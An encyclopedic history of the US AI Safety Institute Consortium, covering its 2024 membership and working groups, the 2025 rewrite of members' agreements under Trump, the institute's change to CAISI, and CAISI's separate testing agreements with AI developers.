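# The US AI Safety Institute Consortium after the Institute Became CAISI

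## The consortium at the end of 2024

The AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) was a group of companies, universities, civil society organisations and public bodies that the US government brought together in February 2024 to help develop ways of testing artificial intelligence systems and managing their risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, ran the consortium in support of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a unit NIST had set up a few months earlier. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established AISI as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium. At the end of 2024, before these changes, the presidential order behind both bodies was still in force.

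### The agency, the institute and the consortium

*AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a set of slides from June 2024, describes NIST's mission as promoting US innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. NIST's best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.

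The institute and the consortium both grew out of Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023, which gave NIST a set of tasks with deadlines. According to NIST (2023), these included a generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance on authenticating human-made content and watermarking AI-made content, benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, and environments for testing AI systems. The government announced AISI on 1 November 2023 at the UK's AI Safety Summit, and NIST called for consortium members the next day.

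NIST described the consortium from the start as part of the institute. At the launch, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, called it "a critical pillar", in remarks recorded in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*. Unlike the consortium, AISI was a government unit with a staff. Elizabeth Kelly led it, Elham Tabassi was its first chief technology officer, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. It had offices in San Francisco and Washington. Kelly's part of the June 2024 slides set out a plan for AISI to test the most advanced models directly, beginning with capabilities that could threaten national security, and to write guidance and do its own research.

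The consortium consisted of its members' agreements with NIST. People from the member organisations worked on common problems with scientists from AISI and the AI Innovation Lab, another group within NIST. Members did not have to take part in the institute's model tests, which the institute could run without going through the consortium.

In August 2024 AISI signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI to gain access to their models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Both companies already belonged to the consortium, which suggests that membership alone did not settle the terms of access. For national security work, AISI also had a taskforce of federal agencies called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which Government Technology's *Federal Task Force to Identify Implications of Evolving AI*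 describes. Readers therefore cannot infer what happened to the consortium after 2024 from news of the institute's model tests.

### What a member signed

Each member joined by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. Under the federal statute, the laboratory may contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property but may not pay the other party. The outside party may contribute money as well as these resources. A CRADA is therefore neither a grant nor a purchase, and joining AISIC brought no federal funding.

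A CRADA can be an agreement between two parties, but for a consortium NIST uses a common text. In *A USAISI Workshop*, slides for prospective members in late 2023, Tabassi and Taylor wrote that "everyone signs the same one". They pointed to earlier NIST consortia on genome editing, benchmark human genomes, flow cytometry (a method of measuring cells) and rapid microbial testing, where competing firms could settle questions of measurement together. NIST drew up a template for AISIC in December 2023 and put an evaluation copy on its website, so organisations could read the terms before committing themselves. The common text also allowed NIST to put new terms to the entire membership by revising one document, which became important in 2025.

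Organizations applied to join by sending NIST a letter of interest. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked each applicant to state the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services or data it would use. Applicants were to leave out proprietary information because NIST would not treat the letters as confidential. NIST said it would select participants from the complete letters "on a first come, first served basis" and then offer them the CRADA. It might offer a separate agreement to organizations that cannot lawfully sign a CRADA.

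Members paid $1,000 a year, according to VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium*. Even if all of the roughly 290 members at the end of 2024 had paid in full, the fees would have totalled about $290,000, very little for a national research programme. The more valuable contributions were to be in kind. The notice lists many kinds of expertise that NIST hoped to draw on, including AI metrology (the science of measuring AI systems), red-teaming, psychometrics and economic analysis. Members could also offer models, data, computing infrastructure, or rooms for visiting researchers and workshops. In the notice, NIST set no minimum for any of these contributions and did not promise to use what a member offered.

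NIST promised in the notice that the consortium's work "will be open and transparent". It repeated the phrase in its answers to applicants' questions, where it referred anyone concerned about intellectual property to the CRADA. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far NIST kept this promise. By the end of 2024 the public could read the names of the members and working groups and NIST's short accounts of meetings, but these were not enough to follow the work.

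### The members

NIST's first press release gave applicants until 2 December 2023, while the founding notice allowed letters "on an ongoing basis". According to NIST, organisations had 75 days, ending on 15 January 2024, and sent more than 600 letters.

When Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024, NIST put its membership at more than 200. Tabassi's slides showed more than 280 members by June, and NIST reported more than 290 in December, so growth had nearly stopped by the second half of the year. The new members came from organizations that had sent letters before the January deadline, because NIST was still working through those letters and was not inviting new ones.

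About half of the 600 letters had led to membership by December. The other half were not necessarily rejected. In its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), NIST told organisations that had already applied that they remained eligible and would hear whether it had selected or declined them. Some may have lost interest or been unwilling to sign the CRADA. The totals do not separate these cases.

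The inaugural member list, which NIST published in February 2024, covered a wide range of organisations. It included the large AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and the chip designer NVIDIA, as well as JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, the tractor maker Deere & Company and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids. Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and Ohio State were among the universities. The civil society groups included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Queer in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance. California and Kansas joined through their technology departments. The list also included several small organisations that mainly test or study advanced models for dangerous behaviour, among them METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

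The list gives only an approximate count of members. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, appears twice. The University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo each have two entries, for different institutes. Five entries are labelled "provisional", including Stability AI and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. "More than 200" is reliable enough, but small differences between totals do not mean much.

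At the launch, NIST collected public statements from members about what they hoped to contribute. Most express support without committing to anything specific, but a few are more definite. Adobe offered its experience helping to lead an open standard for recording the origin of digital content. Civic Hacker, a small software firm, said it was contributing staff, software, prototypes and memos. California's chief information security officer wrote that state agencies were developing their own guidelines for judging generative AI, which would inform whether and how the agencies used it. These are statements of intention from the first week, not evidence of what anyone had delivered by December.

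### The five working groups

NIST divided the consortium's work among five groups. Tabassi's June 2024 slides list their names, and the tasks in the founding notice roughly indicate each group's purpose.

The group on risk management for generative AI worked on applying the Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The synthetic content group covered how to authenticate, detect and label AI-made material, including deepfakes. The capability evaluations group worked on guidance and benchmarks for finding out what a model can do, focusing mostly on abilities that could cause harm. The red-teaming group covered methods for deliberately attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. The safety and security group covered secure ways of developing generative AI, especially what the order called dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models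 that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety.

A member could join more than one group. LF AI & Data, the branch of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source AI, reported that people from its generative AI community had joined all five groups (White, Malaika and colleagues).

This was the second arrangement. At the workshop in late 2023, NIST staff had proposed four groups, with red-teaming included in the one on evaluating capabilities. The fourth, "Society and Technology", was to cover subjects including standards and putting the Risk Management Framework into practice. By June 2024 that group was no longer on the list, and there were separate groups for red-teaming and for safety and security. The new groups were a poor fit for some of the nine tasks in the founding notice, such as guidance on the skills AI workers need and research into how people make sense of AI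 in different settings. Members may have pursued these tasks within the new groups anyway, and NIST had other programmes that could take them up. But the change shows that NIST could redraw the division of labour, and that by mid-2024 the groups were focused more on testing and securing models.

The consortium also stayed close to the executive order. Tabassi's slide on it shows the working groups' task, to "sustain, scale, and implement" elements of the order, beside a calendar of the deadlines the order had set for NIST. This gave the groups a clear purpose in 2024, but it also tied them to a document that a new president could revoke, and by December the country had elected a new president.

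### The first plenary and the work left open

The members met in person as a full group for the first time in December 2024, at the University of Maryland, about ten months after the launch. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* gives the date as Saturday, 7 December, but NIST created the page on 12 December and referred in it to "this week's event", so the date may be wrong. They met to review the first year and decide research priorities for 2025. NIST listed the topics members presented on, with a few headings under each, but did not include the findings.

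From those presentations, and from what NIST published in the weeks around them, the following was unfinished at the turn of the year:

- The voluntary reporting template, a form for organisations to share data and analysis on how they manage AI risks. It belonged to the Generative AI Profile, the companion to the Risk Management Framework by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) dates to 26 July 2024. The profile was complete. Members presented "key findings" on the template in December, and NIST issued no template with its account of the meeting.

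- Methods for judging whether a foundation model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Members had takeaways on assessing capabilities, on threat modelling (working out who might do harm and by what steps) and on the design of evaluations. AISI had a parallel inquiry open: in October it had asked the public for information through NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), which dealt with models built for those sciences.

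- Safeguards against deliberate misuse, in particular for models that a company runs on its own computers and offers to customers as a service. Members had assessed the difficulties and proposed next steps, which puts this work at an earlier stage than the template.

- NIST AI 800-1, AISI's guidance for developers on misuse risk. The version in circulation was the first public draft, U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from July. A second followed on 15 January 2025, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on it until 15 March. That text, U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. It went out under the institute's name, and NIST credited the improvements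 to more than 70 outside experts who had commented on the first draft, without saying how much, if anything, came from the consortium's groups.

- New members. The consortium was closed to them in December, and NIST wrote that it "expects to open a new member application process in 2025".

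## The members' agreement rewritten, January to May 2025

In early March 2025, about three months before AISI's name changed in June, NIST sent the consortium's members a revised version of their CRADA. President Trump had already revoked the executive order that NIST had founded the consortium to serve, and AISI had been expecting for two weeks to lose most of its staff.

### The orders of January 2025

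On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. It was one of 78 Biden-era measures he cancelled in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), and he gave no reason there related to AI. Three days later he set out a replacement policy in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In a letter to the Speaker of the House that March, Trump attributed the revocation to Executive Order 14148, though some accounts attribute it to 14179.

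The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told three of his advisers to immediately review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. He also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days, by 22 July. In his order of 20 January, Trump had also told every agency, including NIST, to stop carrying out what he called "unlawful and radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

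Neither order mentions AISI or the consortium. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that revoking Biden's order did not undo the institute's creation.

The members' contracts were even more secure. NIST's founding notice of 2023 described the consortium as "in service of the priorities and taskings" in Biden's order, but it cited sections of the US Code as legal authority, including the one that allows federal laboratories to make CRADAs. A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so the revocation removed the consortium's stated purpose but left its agreements in force. Some of the original members still had active CRADAs in 2026, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

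NIST had nonetheless set up the consortium under Biden's order, so it fell within the review that Trump had called for. That gave NIST a reason to look at the agreement again, although it is not known whether the review led to the revision.

### The threat to NIST's staff

AISI and NIST had both lost their leaders by the middle of February. Locascio left NIST at the start of the year to head the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates US standards, and Kelly announced in early February that she was leaving AISI. On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half the staff working on CHIPS for America, the federal programme that supports semiconductor manufacturing and research. Axios concluded that the cuts would leave AISI "gutted".

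Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, is more cautious. Its reporters put the number at up to roughly 500 and had heard that some employees had already received verbal notice, but that officials had not settled the final scope. They wrote only that AISI's staff "could also face cuts". Meyer put NIST's workforce at about 3,400 at the time, so the full plan would have removed about one in seven employees.

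AISI was vulnerable to the planned dismissals of probationary employees because it was little more than a year old and most of its staff were still on probation. Probation covers an agency's recent hires and some employees it has transferred or promoted, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains, and it does not imply poor performance. Agencies can dismiss probationary employees much more easily than other civil servants, and on the first day of the new administration the government's personnel office had suggested that agencies consider doing so.

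AISI's work on AI safety may also have made it a target. Axios wrote that it was too early to tell whether the administration wanted to remove AISI's staff because of their work or because they were the easiest to fire. The planned cuts favour the second explanation, at least in part, because the CHIPS offices, which were also new but did not work on AI safety, would have lost more than half their staff.

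Most of the objections concerned AISI's own testing, but one, from Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, concerned its work with outside organisations. She told Meyer that the institute had a basic role in coordinating work the whole industry needed. Jim Secreto, Raimondo's former deputy chief of staff, argued in Axios that even an administration that wanted a different policy should keep the technical staff who could carry it out.

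On Monday 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15 per cent of the number in the February plan. Of these, 42 were from the CHIPS offices, and Axios (2025) reported that none were technical staff. Later that week, Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* reported that AISI had so far escaped the cuts because of resistance in Congress, general support for the institute in the technology industry, and the technical expertise of its staff. The last reason fits the 3 March dismissals. The first two are Axios's own interpretation, and no official confirmed them.

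The same article disclosed that AISI had an unannounced agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed under Biden. Musk was then leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort behind many of the federal dismissals, so some former officials and industry observers took the agreement as a good sign for AISI. xAI had not joined the consortium, so the agreement was no particular reason to expect the consortium to survive too.

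Locascio and Kelly certainly left, but it is not known whether the people who ran the consortium from day to day were affected. By Axios's figures, 31 of the dismissals were outside the CHIPS offices, and none of the reports identifies anyone from the consortium among them. Axios also said that no technical staff lost their jobs, but that does not cover administrators, who would have organised meetings and handled members' paperwork. Part of the work was also done outside AISI. In 2023 the contact for applicants was an agreements officer in NIST's Technology Partnerships Office, so someone could still have sent out and collected contracts even if AISI had lost most of its staff.

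### The wording before and after

Members received the new agreement around the time of these dismissals. WIRED was the first to report on it, later in March, and EMEA Tribune reprinted the article as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. Readers can check some of the old wording against the founding notice, which NIST published about a month before it drew up the original agreement.

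| Subject | Before March 2025 | Revised agreement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills NIST expected of members | "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" on the list | None of the three | The old terms are in the 2023 notice; WIRED alone reports the deletion |
| Discrimination | Work on discriminatory behaviour by AI models | No such work | WIRED alone |
| Origin of content | Tools "for authenticating content and tracking its provenance" | No such tools | The 2023 notice has a similar task; WIRED alone reports this wording and its deletion |
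| AI-made content | "Labeling synthetic content" | No such task | A 2024 working group covered the subject; WIRED alone reports this wording and its deletion |
| Political bias | No such request | Priority for "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" | WIRED alone, but close to Executive Order 14179 |
| National advantage | No such aim | One working group to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position" | WIRED alone, but close to Executive Order 14179 |

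The evidence is strongest for the skills, because all three deleted terms were among the 17 areas of expertise in which NIST had invited help in 2023. The same list included "trustworthy AI", which WIRED did not list among the deletions. The notice indicates what NIST wanted from applicants, but the agreement they later signed may have worded some of it differently.

The new wording can't be checked in the same way, but it resembles Executive Order 14179. "Ideological bias", "human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness" all appear in the order, the last two side by side and in the same sequence. Whoever drafted the revision very likely had the order at hand, which makes WIRED's account more credible. By 11 April, Whitford (2025) was also reporting in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive against ideological bias had begun to reach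 government scientists and their outside partners.

The deletions about synthetic content also follow from the change of executive orders, because Biden's order had told NIST to work on the subject, and that instruction lapsed with the order. But NIST addressed its request for new testing tools to a working group, so it evidently meant to keep at least some of the groups.

### What the researchers objected to

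A researcher at an organisation working with AISI, who asked WIRED for anonymity for fear of reprisal, thought the deletions showed plainly what the administration did not value. The researcher expected ordinary users to suffer if nobody checked whether algorithms discriminated by income or other characteristics, and accused many colleagues of courting Republicans to keep a place in discussions of AI safety. Another person who spoke to WIRED, and who had worked with AISI in the past, found the new aims too vague to use and asked, "What does it even mean for humans to flourish?"

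Stella Biderman, executive director of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, was the only one to speak under her own name. She said the changes came more or less directly from the White House, and she was not surprised that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". That was a reasonable view after the events of February, but she was inferring the White House's role. WIRED could not establish whether David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, or anyone else there had been involved.

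How much harm the revision could do depends on how much the agreement had governed members' work. Members had no minimum contribution to meet, so they could treat the list of skills as more an invitation than a duty. WIRED thought it uncertain whether the new wording would make much difference to most researchers, and reported no ban on studying fairness. Members could presumably keep studying it with their own money, but they stood to lose NIST's interest in the subject, and with it the chance of getting their methods into federal guidance. That loss would matter a good deal to a member such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, whose main subject is discrimination, but little to a chip designer.

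### The administration's case

The White House did not immediately respond to WIRED's request for comment, so the administration's reasons have to be inferred from its other statements and orders. In Executive Order 14179, Trump argued that the United States could keep its lead only by developing AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that some existing policies were barriers to innovation. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the contest over AI.

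Howard Lutnick, who as Commerce Secretary would oversee NIST, took a milder line. Meyer reports that Lutnick praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing and called for a "light-touch" approach to AI modelled on cybersecurity, in which the United States would set standards for the rest of the world to follow. On that view, a consortium for developing measurements and tests was worth keeping, and it was reasonable to ask it to strengthen America's position because that is the purpose of standards.

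Trump did not define "ideological bias" in the January order. He made his meaning clearer only on 23 July, more than four months after members had received the new agreement, when he signed an order on the AI systems that federal agencies buy. According to Michigan Public (2025), the biases covered by the July order include diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism". Trump said that the government would deal only with AI that pursued "truth, fairness and strict impartiality".

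Both sides claimed to want fairness, but they were concerned with different problems. WIRED's anonymous researcher was worried about models that treat people worse because of their income or background, while Trump objected to models that, as he saw it, developers had adjusted to suit a political view of such differences. A testing programme could in principle measure both. Political bias is also a legitimate research subject. WIRED cited a 2021 study which found that Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning views. The difficulty for members in March was that NIST had asked them to reduce political bias, which the order did not define, and had stopped asking for work on the other kind.

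There was also an argument against the word "safety" that was unrelated to Trump's views on bias. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), which argued for making AISI permanent, called "safety institute" something of a misnomer because safety is only one of the qualities that NIST looks for in a trustworthy system. Britain had renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who supported AISI, planned to reintroduce a bill that would rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. But this argument accounts for only one of the three deleted skills. Brookings, quoting NIST's Risk Management Framework, listed fairness among the other qualities of trustworthy AI, so NIST was still recommending fairness to everyone else after dropping it from its members' agreement.

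### Whether members had to sign

It is not publicly known whether members had to sign the new agreement, by what date, or what would happen to any that declined. A CRADA is a contract, which one party ordinarily cannot change without the other's consent, so members probably had to accept the revision in some form. Because the text was the same for all members, each had little room to negotiate. A member that disliked the new terms may have had to accept them or leave, unless NIST let it continue under the old ones.

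No press report from that spring names a member that refused or withdrew. This is only weak evidence that none did, because a member could have let its participation lapse without announcing it, and at least one researcher was afraid to criticise the change openly. The membership figures do not help either. Brookings reported more than 280 members in mid-March, but NIST had used the same figure since the previous June, and even a dozen departures might not have changed it.

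In November 2025, a page on NIST's website still described the consortium as supporting "safe and trustworthy" AI and offered an evaluation copy of the CRADA. The page did not mention that NIST had sent members a revised agreement eight months earlier.

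## The consortium during CAISI's first year, June 2025 to May 2026

On 3 June 2025, three months after NIST sent members the revised agreement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn AISI into CAISI, which would stay within NIST. In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

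### Lutnick's statement

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks:

- Write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
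- Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
- Look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden means of access or control).
- Develop and run tests with other parts of government, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.
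- Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

Lutnick did not mention the consortium, although NIST had called it "a core element" of the institute in 2023. A week later NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, briefed the agency's outside advisory committee. His slides (Burkhardt 2025, *NIST Announcements*) include one on the change to CAISI and nothing on the consortium. A press statement and a single slide leave out a great deal, so this is poor evidence that anyone had decided to drop it. But both Lutnick and Burkhardt described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. The consortium had also included universities, civil society groups and state governments in that research, and neither man said where they would now take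 part.

Security and competitiveness account for nearly everything on Lutnick's list. He did not assign CAISI any work on discrimination, privacy, AI-made content or the skills workers need, and the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. CAISI kept the centre of AISI's planned testing, which in 2024 was to begin with capabilities that could threaten national security. It was also to assess adversaries' systems and the state of international competition, which went beyond AISI's plan, so the new mission was not simply a narrower version of the old one. The work abroad changed direction more than it shrank. In November 2024 the United States was about to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whereas CAISI was to push back against other countries' rules.

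Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name and credited support from both parties. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. He also found it somewhat contradictory that Lutnick promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to stop standards from limiting innovators. Lutnick's complaint about "censorship and regulations" is hard to apply to AISI, whose guidance was voluntary.

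Three of the consortium's five working groups, on capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security, had obvious counterparts among CAISI's tasks. The group on risk management for generative AI could perhaps contribute to voluntary standards. The synthetic content group had no counterpart, and according to WIRED, NIST had already removed the labelling of such content from the members' agreement in March.

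### The recommendation in the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department convene "the NIST AI Consortium", a name NIST did not announce until ten months later. The consortium would establish a new measurement science to identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics to promote the development of AI", in the words of the unofficial copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

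A measurement science for AI would consist of agreed methods for testing systems, so that two laboratories examining the same system could compare their results and know how far to trust them. NIST had given the consortium this purpose from the beginning, and most of the plan's recommendation comes almost word for word from the founding notice of 2023, which NIST's *Federal Register Notice* (2025) reproduces. In 2023 NIST wanted the results to serve the responsible use of AI as well as its development, specified that the AI should be "safe and trustworthy", and gave special attention to the most advanced systems. The recommendation differs at the end, where it keeps "development" but omits these other elements.

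Despite that cut, work on reliability could continue under the new purpose with little change. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system needs to know how often it fails, regardless of whether the government aims to protect patients or to sell more software. The plan uses similar reasoning elsewhere, when it attributes slow adoption in fields such as health care partly to distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for governance and reducing risk. Work on harms that do not discourage buyers, or that fall on people other than the buyer, would be harder to justify.

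The cut also removed the special attention to the most advanced models. The plan gives CAISI much of the work on those models, including testing Chinese ones for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It also has CAISI help the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, with a programme on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), control and robustness. Many people would consider these subjects part of AI safety, and several consortium members specialised in them, but the plan does not connect them with the consortium.

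The plan also did not give the consortium a budget, a deadline or a schedule. It was more specific about CAISI, calling for federal agencies and researchers to meet under CAISI's auspices at least twice a year to share what they had learned about building evaluations. A university laboratory could attend these meetings without belonging to the consortium. The plan also called for NIST to bring together companies and academics to develop standards in particular fields, such as energy and agriculture, but again did not specify whether the consortium would be involved.

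The plan is not a statute, and it lists both recommendations on meetings under "Recommended Policy Actions". NIST nevertheless treated the one on the consortium as an instruction. Its notice of 29 May 2026 described the consortium's work as "mandated by America's AI Action Plan" (NIST, 2026). The plan thus gave the consortium a stated purpose in federal policy again, six months after Trump revoked the order the consortium was founded to serve.

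### Traces of activity

NIST's web pages provide most of the dated evidence about the following months, but a recent update did not mean a page was current. On 5 June 2025, two days after Lutnick's statement, NIST updated its answers to applicants' questions. The consortium was still closed to new letters of interest, and NIST promised to announce a reopening widely. But NIST left in place a statement that the consortium's activities "will commence" once enough organisations had sent in signed letters, even though the original deadline for letters had passed eighteen months earlier and members had met in Maryland six months earlier. NIST also updated its original call for members on 7 August 2025, but that update isn't good evidence of activity either.

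In December 2024, NIST said it expected to open applications in 2025. On 19 November 2025, it was still turning new applicants away on its questions and answers page. NIST created a web page for submitting letters of interest on 19 December, so someone at the agency was by then preparing to admit new members. Organisations may not have been able to apply from that day, since web editors often create a page well before they publish it, and NIST has since rewritten this one. As late as 19 March 2026, NIST was telling interested organisations on the consortium's main page to wait for an announcement. It made its public call on 29 May 2026.

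The main page had changed in other ways by March. NIST had already titled it "NIST AI Consortium", the name from the Action Plan, more than two months before announcing the change. In the early version from 2024, NIST wrote of laying the foundation "for AI safety across the world", which it later changed to "global AI metrology". NIST had also replaced AISI's email address with one for the consortium, and did not mention CAISI. This suggests that NIST had come to treat the consortium as a project of the whole agency rather than part of the renamed institute, which would fit the Action Plan's wording. It is not known which office was running the consortium.

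None of this is evidence of research. When NIST announced the new name in May, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* called it the first news of the consortium in some time and reported that NIST had not made public any records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. FedScoop applied this to the whole period since the consortium's creation, which is too broad, because NIST had named the working groups and published a short account of the first plenary. The claim is much more accurate for the twelve months after June 2025, because there is no public NIST account of a second plenary in that period or of any working group's results.

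This secrecy is difficult to reconcile with the promise of "open and transparent" work, which NIST made in 2023 and still repeated on the consortium's page in March 2026. NIST could argue that it meant openness among the members. The phrase introduces a "hub for interested parties" in both versions of the page, and the application page, as it stood in October 2026, promised members the full list of activities, goals and outcomes. But an outside reader in 2023 is unlikely to have understood the promise that way. The secrecy is even odder given the consortium's subject, because a method of measurement is of little use until people outside the group that devised it can try it.

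Members may well have known more than NIST published. NIST had told interested organisations to expect news of particular opportunities through its general AI email list, and it could also write to members directly, so it could have called for contributions without posting anything on its website. FedScoop's complaint was about what the agency had released, so individual members could still have described their own part in the work. The federal shutdown of October and November 2025 may also explain some of the silence, because NIST does not update most of its website during a lapse in funding, according to a notice above its account of the first plenary.

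NIST's later descriptions of this period do not quite agree. In its notice of 29 May 2026, NIST stated that the consortium's "collaborative research activities are ongoing", but in a press release the same day it wrote that it was "restarting" the chemical and biological security group, so at least that group had stopped at some point. Two months later, NIST told members in answers to their questions that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

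"Ongoing" is the weakest evidence among these statements. It appears in the notice's section for dates, which an agency has to fill in, and it may mean only that the consortium still existed and had no fixed end date. "Resume in earnest" was an answer to people who would have noticed if it were wrong. It implies that the consortium did little for a period, though "in earnest" suggests that some work may have continued. Most likely, the agreements stayed in force while joint work slowed or stopped, but the dates and extent of the pause remain unknown.

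### Agreements with single developers

CAISI's direct work with AI companies is much easier to follow than the consortium's. It began with the memoranda that AISI signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST wrote at the time that the institute would receive major new models from the companies before and after public release. The work continued after AISI became CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes it as a task from the Action Plan, meant to protect the private sector from AI security risks such as malicious hackers. OpenAI published its own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on 12 September 2025. NIST released nothing about the consortium's work during the same months.

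On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios had reported in 2025 that xAI signed an unannounced agreement during the Biden years, so this one may not be its first. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The changes to the terms are not public.

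By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to a NIST announcement reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The total is NIST's own count, and it does not show how many evaluations concerned each developer or whether any led a company to change or delay a model.

Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A company normally trains its model to refuse requests for help with, say, a chemical weapon. Testers who see only a refusal learn that the safeguard worked once. To find out what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguard, they need a version that will answer.

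A developer would be unwise to give such a version to a consortium of more than 280 organisations. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and the recipients would include the developer's competitors, since Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all belonged to the consortium. The members' agreement had intellectual property provisions, but those govern who owns and may use the results of joint work, and they would not reassure a company about showing a rival its next product.

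The new agreements also allow for testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's statement of June 2025 gave CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations. Testing whether a model could help design a weapon may require comparing its answers with secret information, which testers need security clearances to see. By contrast, NIST had opened the consortium to any organisation with something to contribute, and at the launch in 2024 it planned to work with organisations from "like-minded nations" as well.

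Separate agreements are also easier to adapt. Fox Business reported that CAISI had drafted its agreements to allow for further advances in AI. CAISI could renegotiate with two companies without consulting anyone else, whereas NIST had to send every member an amendment to change the consortium's common text.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI could turn to other parts of government for expertise that AI companies and its own staff lacked. AISI had set up the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024, about two weeks before the consortium's first plenary. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding participants: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. AISI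 chaired the taskforce.

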